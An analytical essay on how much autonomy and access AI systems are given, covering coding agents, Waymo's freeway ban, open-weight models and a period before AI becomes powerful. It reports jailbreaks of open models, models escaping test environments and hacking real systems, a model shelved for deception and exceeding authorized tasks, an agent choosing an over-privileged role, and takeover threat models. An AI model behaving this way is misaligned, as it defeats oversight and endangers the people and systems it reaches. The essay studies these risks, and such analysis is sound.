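The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also studying its own product. People do better with other kinds of decision. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but 3% of its requests to take a single action. A company that wants people to stay involved might do better to ask them about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

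In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The new default probably makes accidents less likely. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the automated check caught the mismatch. But users now rely on one AI system to restrain another, and the check could fail if both systems share a weakness.

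### What users have allowed

Users were already granting more autonomy before that change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious uses.

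New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. This fits the idea that a good record builds trust, although people who distrust the tool may also stop using it long before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Many seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This works well when they can undo a mistake, but it is too late to step in after an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible, but that was still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

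OpenAI's data show a similar rise in delegation. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three universities of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The share of active users of OpenAI's products at outside organizations who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17%. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. These figures show that people are handing over longer jobs, but they don't measure how closely people check the results.

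The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one, so capability does not fully explain the trend toward more autonomy. Anthropic says its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The gap leaves people room to be cautious, but autonomy could also rise quickly without any new model.

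### Rivals and reliance

A cautious company may hesitate to keep human approval if its rivals drop it. Anthropic reports that among business customers who have adopted the automated check, its users complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily make the code better. But a manager who believes the figure has a reason to adopt the check too. If every company does, none gains a lasting advantage, and all of them take on the added risk. They might all have preferred a rule requiring everyone to keep human approval, even though each was unwilling to keep it while its rivals did not.

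Competition pushes companies to give AI systems more access, and reliance on those systems makes the access hard to take back. Suppose the shop regrets its decision after a year. Its 42 reviewers have moved to other jobs, and the model now makes 100,000 changes a day, so restoring approval would take more than 400 trained people. The shop may also have nobody left who understands the servers well enough to check the changes.

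How far this has happened is harder to measure. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but many of them may still be able to do the work without it.

### Limits inside a company

Some organizations deliberately give a system less autonomy than it could handle. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a framework for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates the two separately. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5:

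- At A1, a person does the work and calls on the agent for single tasks.
- At A2, the agent only gives advice.
- At A3, the agent acts under supervision, with approval or some way to reverse or limit the harm.
- At A4, people set the goals and limits but do not approve each step.
- At A5, people set only the policies.

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider lower levels. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

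One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 but operates at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but operates at A2, where it is only allowed to advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

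These examples show that a company can use a capable system without giving it all the autonomy it could handle. But each system is only one level below its ceiling, and the ceiling rises with capability, so keeping a one-level gap would still give the system more autonomy with every improvement. Zheng and colleagues also expect the company to raise the limits on some tasks as its methods of checking improve. The framework's attention to reversibility is its most durable part, because a better adviser does not make equipment easier to pull out of a well.

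Autonomy does not have to rise with access. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that the less people correct an agent, the narrower its reach should be. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries on an internal dashboard can run almost unattended, because it cannot change any official record. An agent that submits legal filings should wait for a person's approval.

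How much an AI system should be allowed to do depends partly on what its model can do reliably by itself, so better models would justify looser limits. Safin and Balta point out that the law can impose a separate limit. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and buying a better model does not remove a company's duty to comply.

### A safer driver loses the freeway

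On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, despite their very good safety record. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were blocking traffic.

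Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* recounts that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of trouble with construction zones. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and it later resumed the rides.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

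The ban is consistent with these figures. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways because the company has not driven enough miles on them for a comparison, so the 82% figure does not show that its cars are safer there. A driver can also be excellent on average and still repeatedly make one kind of dangerous mistake. Waymo notes that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents, but a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people.

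Until then, Waymo's access had grown along with its record. It started freeway rides in November 2025, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025). Later that month, the DMV expanded the area where the cars could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. California's permit rules require this kind of gradual progression. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) explains that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. For ordinary cars, each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles.

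Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Access will therefore still depend on capability, but a specific one that the regulator judges. The shop in the example judged for itself whether the model was good enough, and it profited from deciding that it was.

### Where limits last

The three cases differ in who sets the limit and whether competitors answer to the same authority.

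| | Coding agents | ExxonMobil's engineering adviser | Waymo on California freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The user or employer, starting from the developer's default | The company | A state regulator |
| Do competitors answer to the same authority? | No | No | Yes, within California |
| Can people undo a serious mistake? | Often | Rarely | Not if it injures someone |
| Recent change | Less human approval | Advice only, as of July 2026 | Access withdrawn in November 2026 |

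The three cases are consistent with the idea that limits last longer when the people who would benefit from removing them do not control them, though three cases are too few to establish a general rule. A programmer who finds permission requests tedious can turn them off in seconds. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests. ExxonMobil's limits are harder to change because they go through a formal review, and the company would pay for much of the damage if it got them wrong. ExxonMobil could still loosen them if a rival cut its costs by letting similar systems act directly. The framework is too recent to show how the company would respond.

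The DMV's order restricts only Waymo. But other companies also need the department's permission to deploy driverless cars in California, so a driverless rival cannot win Waymo's freeway passengers by ignoring the rules. The threat behind the order is credible because Cruise, another driverless car company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. But the same paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, so the DMV was not regulating several firms in a close race. The ban, which is less than a month old, may show that a regulator can restrict a capable system, but it is little evidence of how long a restriction would last under strong competition.

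Driverless cars also fail in public, whereas a coding agent that takes too much access may leave only a line in a log. A video of an officer swerving in front of a Waymo circulated widely before the order became known. But public failures are a poor substitute for systematic data. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader reporting requirements within the state.

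The freeway ban also caused fairly little disruption. Waymo still carries passengers on city streets, and people who need the freeway can drive or hire a human driver. If California relied on driverless trucks to deliver most of its food and had few human drivers left, its regulator would find it much harder to give a similar order, even after a far worse incident.

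## Open weights and outside developers

When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, Waymo could take them off because it operated all of them. The developer of a language model often has less control over what its model can access. Customers decide what to connect the model to, and if the developer has published the weights, it may not know who is running the model.

### Three degrees of control

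A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to customers over a network, or publish its weights for anyone to download.

| | Inside the company | Over a network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model's tools? | The developer | Mostly the customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Can the developer see how people use it? | Yes | Only what passes through its servers | No |
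| Can the developer repair weak safeguards? | Yes | Yes | Only in later versions |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

A company with full control of its own systems may still give them considerable access. The agents behind OpenAI's breach in July 2026 were working inside the company. But a company can take back access that it manages itself, as OpenAI did afterwards.

A customer who uses a model over a network sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can log these exchanges, filter them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. But the tools are on the customer's side. If the online shop's model writes a command to delete a server, the developer can see the command but may not know whether the server is a spare or holds all the shop's customer records, and can't be sure that an employee will check the command first. Logging and bans also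 don't catch everyone. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used closed models, whose weights are private, against at least 14 companies.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban people or withdraw it. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. The models seldom refused requests from AISI's testers. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

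Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had similar results with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, they report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of SaferAI's cyberattack or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai could presumably have trained its models to refuse more often, which would have stopped casual misuse but probably not somebody willing to retrain the model.

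A developer can sell access to a model over a network before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). It published them on November 4. If a customer had discovered something alarming in the 12 days before that, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model.

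Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that a thief might take a newer model than any company would publish, and honest researchers and defenders would gain nothing from it. The size of the files offers some protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes, and copying it at 100 megabits per second would take about 33 hours. A company that limits and watches its outgoing traffic would have some time to notice the theft.

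### The most permissive user

Withholding access from a capable AI can keep it weak in practice, but once its weights are public, this works only if everyone who runs it withholds access. In the toy model, the administrator was critical only because people had granted it four units of access instead of the adviser's one. If a developer published such an AI's weights, its danger would depend far more on the most access anyone gave it than on the typical amount. If each of 50,000 independent operators had a one-in-10,000 chance of granting four units, the chance that at least one would do so is more than 99%.

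People can only give a model access to things they control. A reckless hobbyist could remove every approval step, give the model his bank login and leave it running for a month, but he could not connect it to the power grid. The grid's operators could, and they have strong reasons to be careful. So the most permissive user determines the most autonomy any copy of the model will have, but whether any copy gets direct control of something important depends on a much smaller group of people.

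This limit is weaker for a model that can acquire access by itself. A company that runs such a model can keep it in a sandbox and monitor it, which is part of what *s* stood for in the toy model. A hobbyist may remove those barriers out of curiosity or a wish for easy money, even if he doesn't want a catastrophe. Then only the security of other people's systems would limit the model, and his one unit of access might be enough for it to start acquiring more.

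A test with the safeguards switched off, like AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, is a much better guide to the risk from an open model than from a closed one, because any user of an open model could remove its safeguards.

### How far behind open models are

How soon an open model could match Astra's skill at cyberattacks depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

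The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. On October 16, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place this between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

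The subject tested probably explains much of the difference. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch's general index and found an average lag close to Raschka's figure. Even within cybersecurity, the lag varies with the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills, but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the comparison on long attacks weaker because it has fewer tests of that kind.

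The figures also depend on when they were measured. Epoch published its figure before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both figures grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days on December 3, although the model had not changed. GLM-5.3 had been available for at least a month when Epoch measured it, so the cyber lag would have been closer to five or six months on its release day.

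The choice of tests can make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train open models on material that resembles the public tests. A general index that relies heavily on public tests would then understate the lag.

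All of these estimates leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Raschka points out, so the lag behind the best existing AI is longer. Capabilities can also improve a lot in a few months, as they did from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models on AISI's hardest network.

GPT-6 Astra was already on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. If open models continued to lag by six to seven months, one with similar cyber skill would appear by about May 2027. AISI found that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to between four and seven. It cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training on feedback from their many users. Even so, a company that restricts its own model can probably keep others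 from getting that level of capability for months rather than years.

### What attackers have done with open models

Attackers already use open models widely enough for governments to notice. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds that let a model carry out a cyberattack with little human help. Their makers originally intended them for red teaming, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems to find weak points.

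The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models, so if a developer bans one account, the attacker can move to another. The NCSC does not say how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resold access, so we can't tell from its account how much attackers would lose if nobody published weights.

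According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit known kinds of weakness and give the typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. The agency thinks good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, it expected most criminal groups to repurpose commercial and open models to do more of what they already did.

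This is fairly encouraging on the question of access, because people who never use an AI model can limit what somebody else's model reaches by closing old security holes in their own systems. But the attacks are preventable only if organizations close those holes, and many have left them open for years. The attacks the NCSC has seen may also be the easiest to detect, because current frameworks are noisy. The agency warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth.

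The standard advice to install updates promptly does not cover every case either. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A user who installed every update on the day it arrived would still have been exposed, but Firefox's developers could have closed the gap by getting fixes to users sooner.

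### The case for publishing

Most of the argument for open weights rests on the developer's loss of control over the model, which is also what worries critics. A developer cannot change or withdraw an open model, so a hospital or a small company can build on it without fearing that it will disappear. Users can run it without sending any data to its developer and adapt it to their own work.

Researchers benefit because some safety research requires the weights, including, according to AISI, part of its own. Someone with only network access can ask a model questions and read the answers, but someone with the weights can also examine and alter its internal workings and see how its behavior changes. Publishing weights therefore lets people outside a few companies study fairly capable AI and check developers' claims about it, though some months after closed models reach the same level. Everyone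 else, including attackers, gets the model at the same time. A company could instead lend its weights to selected researchers under supervision, which would avoid giving attackers the model but let the company decide who may investigate it.

Fasano and colleagues criticize Z.ai but acknowledge that defenders gain too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. A defender may prefer an open model because running it on the defender's own computers keeps the records of an attack private, and because it will not refuse to analyze malicious code. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC who co-wrote its November post, thinks attackers will gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

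The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has defended open models against warnings he considers exaggerated. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected users, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Lambert argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level of skill and that little had changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked.

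In October, people disclosed critical flaws in widely used software at an extraordinary rate. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period he expects. He still thinks people are good at muddling through. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would also have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

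So far the evidence favours Lambert over the most alarming predictions. The damage has been serious, but people have been able to repair it and learn from it, which puts it well short of the critical regime. However, his evidence covers only a few months and only models at the level of GLM-5.3. If each new open model is somewhat more dangerous than the last, people will learn from the releases that go badly but not catastrophically, although they will not be able to withdraw any model once it is released.

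The last argument concerns power over people. If only three or four companies had highly capable AI, they, or a government that controlled them, could decide who may use it and on what terms. Open weights make such control harder. They also fit Carlsmith's suggestion that people keep power widely spread so that no single AI could win. But copies of one open model share the same flaws and, as in Vaid's experiments, might all adopt the same bad habit, so thousands of people running those copies have not spread power among thousands of different AIs.

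### What hardware still limits

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people own a computer that can run it. At half a byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of eleven Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. An ordinary user therefore has to rent hardware or pay a hosting company. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. A host can monitor its customers and refuse some of them, which restores a little of the control that the developer gave up. But a customer who is refused can try another host, or rent hardware and install the model there.

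A single attempt is cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they resemble. But a million such attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 million and need large data centers, whose owners would probably notice.

The need for hardware therefore does little to stop a criminal from using an open model, but it makes overpowering everyone else much harder for the model. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026). Whoever controls those data centers can run far more copies of the same open model than any outlaw could, along with newer closed models. That helps defenders as long as their own AIs don't turn against them. Publishing weights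 also spreads power less evenly than it might seem, since the owners of the most hardware can do the most with them.

The protection also weakens with time, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI models within a year. If that still holds, by the end of 2027 someone with a good gaming computer will be able to run a model as good as today's best, without a host or data center owner who could notice or refuse the job.

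## Whether there is a period in which AI is capable but not yet powerful

A window is a period in which AI is highly capable but does not yet hold, and cannot yet obtain, enough power to cause irreversible harm. During this period, people can study a system that would be dangerous with more access, and survive its mistakes. Open models limit how long any capability can be kept confined, but researchers could still use the time available.

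### What opens and closes the window

In the toy model, the world's defences had a strength of 100, so a system with the administrator's four units of access became critical at a capability of 25. If that counts as highly capable, the period begins there and can last until capability passes 40, the strength of the security that stops a system from gaining access by itself. If capability grows by one unit a month, the period lasts up to 15 months. At twice that pace, it lasts up to seven and a half.

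People also have to reduce a system's access as its capability grows. A system with a capability of 25 is safe with less than four units of access, but one with a capability of 40 is safe only with less than 2.5. If security had a strength of only 25, there would be no window, because any system capable enough to be worth studying could also escape.

There is a period in which AI is capable but not yet powerful, and it begins when the capability appears. It ends as soon as people give the system wide access, less careful people have a rival or open model that is just as capable, or a system becomes able to get that access itself.

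Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1, 2027, and the model could cause irreversible harm if it had wide access. The later dates in the table are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Event that could close the window | Length of the window if nothing closes it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | The company lets the model run its research systems | 14 days |
| March 1 | Customers connect the model to important systems | 59 days |
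| April 1 | A less careful rival reaches the same level | 90 days |
| August 1 | An open model reaches it, and somebody gives that model wide access | 212 days |
| October 1 | A successor can get past the security by itself | 273 days |

Postponing the public release from March to June would not lengthen this period, because the company's own use would already have ended it in January. If the company also kept the model away from its research systems, the period would last until April. The company would need its rival's cooperation to extend it to August. By October, limiting access would not be enough even if everyone did it, and only better security or slower progress could help.

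The rival would close the window for the world but not for the company, which could keep studying its own confined model. The company's findings might come too late to prevent the rival's failure. The company also has to notice that the window has opened. If its testers needed 30 days to discover what the model could do, they would find out two weeks after the model had started running the research systems.

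By this definition, AI in 2026 may already be in such a period, or close to one. Models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, and people have been able to contain and repair the damage from real incidents. But nobody has shown that today's models could do irreversible harm even if they had wide access, and METR expects rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

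### Restricted releases

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it could not share the model with the public. The company feared that it could become a powerful tool for hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). About 150 organizations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards designed to block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, but kept Mythos 5 restricted.

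Somebody found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and the discovery prompted US export controls. By June 16, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) was describing a White House shutdown of the models. Both models were back by July 1, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), and a new filter in Fable 5 blocked that jailbreak more than 99% of the time.

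The public therefore waited about two months for a filtered version. Defenders benefited somewhat from the delay, since Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June about the attack Mythos had found. But according to Lambert, an open model reached a similar level by early autumn, so withholding Mythos could keep such skills from attackers for only about five months.

The restriction also dealt mainly with misuse. It limited who could use Mythos, but did not in itself limit what the model could reach inside the 150 organizations. A restricted release can keep a model away from criminals, but the model can still become powerful if one approved user gives it enough access.

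OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason, its results in alignment tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the results fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

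This is a good example of what a window can achieve, because the company found a fault while it could still decline to release the model. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That left little time to establish that a tendency to deceive had gone, since a model that had just become better at deception might look the same in tests as one that had stopped deceiving.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

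By autumn, some companies were slowing their own research as well as their releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described further steps on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but reports or promises several delays:

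- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
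- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.

Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the training delay. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

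In the dated example, a six-week training delay would move the model's completion from January 1 to February 12. If the rival still finished on April 1, the company's lead would shrink from 90 days to 48. The company would have less time to study the finished model before the rival caught up, although it could use the six weeks to strengthen its security. The 14-day wait before internal use would instead lengthen the window directly, if internal use is what would close it.

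Two groups have used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate how much these measures would slow AI progress. The table's estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The others come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026, of the AI Futures Project).

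| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
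| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress, but it has promised only an experiment. Even a much longer wait has a limited effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

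These estimates concern when capabilities arrive, so they don't directly measure how long a window lasts. But slower progress gives researchers more time to prepare. How much time they need is disputed, though 14 days is far too little by either Amodei's or Lifland's standard. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

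In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) makes a rougher estimate. If six more generations of models lead to one that Anthropic cannot stop, six 14-day waits delay that model by at most 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison describes the delay fairly, but the wait at least gives the company practice. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, values this one partly for that reason.

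Outsiders also need some way to check that a pause is real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Such evaluators could in principle check the pause if they can also see how the company uses its computers.

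### Why use inside the company may come first

An AI company's staff can start using a model as soon as it works, before any launch or contract. They may also connect it to systems that few customers have, such as the computers that train its successors, the stores that hold model weights and the software that monitors other AIs. Ordinary businesses may take years to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but that would not delay its use at the company that built it.

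Internal use can also bring the next danger closer. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI is speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In November, they all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down.

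In the dated example, a successor could get past the company's security by October 1. If using the first model in research doubled the pace of progress from the start, that date would move to mid-May. Giving the first model access to the company's research systems would also shorten the time until a successor no longer needed anyone's permission.

Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. As worded, it would not stop staff from using a new model to maintain the company's security software, for example. Carlsmith uses that same job to illustrate how giving an AI power can make rogue behavior more effective.

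*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code identifying an exact version of the model, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during this period, partly because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a particular version.

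The fixed period might need to grow because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. annawang mentions problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents. A 14-day test cannot show how an agent behaves in the fourth week of a month-long project, yet companies may want the newest models for such work.

Even a model kept in a test environment may gain access to real systems. Johnson describes a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments, and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Kahn (2026) links OpenAI's two-week training pause to a hack of Hugging Face. People could still contain these escapes, so the window did not end. But the escapes show that the last date in the example could come earlier, because a model may acquire access while its developers are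 still deciding how much to grant.

### The mock ruler of a town

Even a long window would be of limited use if researchers could learn little from an AI's behavior during it about how the AI would act afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this worry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country, people could make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching Bob, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. His good behavior in the town therefore shows only how he acts when others can punish him for abusing his power.

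Barak answered in an online discussion that there would be many Bobs, with gradually increasing power. AI systems already do short coding tasks with real consequences. Later ones might do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager in charge of other Bobs. Eventually a Bob might really govern a town, then a province. For disaster to come without warning, all these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He also doubts that an early model would care enough about a later model's success to hide its own intentions for that model's sake.

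This is a strong reply to the example, because a Bob who governs a province has real power to abuse. It is also a reason for capability and access to grow in small steps. A company that keeps a model confined for two years and then puts it in charge of the country never sees how the model would have governed a town or a province.

But the last step, to power that nobody can check, remains untested. A governor who abuses his province still has to fear the national police, unlike a dictator. One participant in the discussion pointed out that researchers might correct every plot they can see, yet miss a brief thought in which the AI decides not to consider a takeover because it can't win yet. They wouldn't learn whether their monitoring catches such thoughts until an AI could win.

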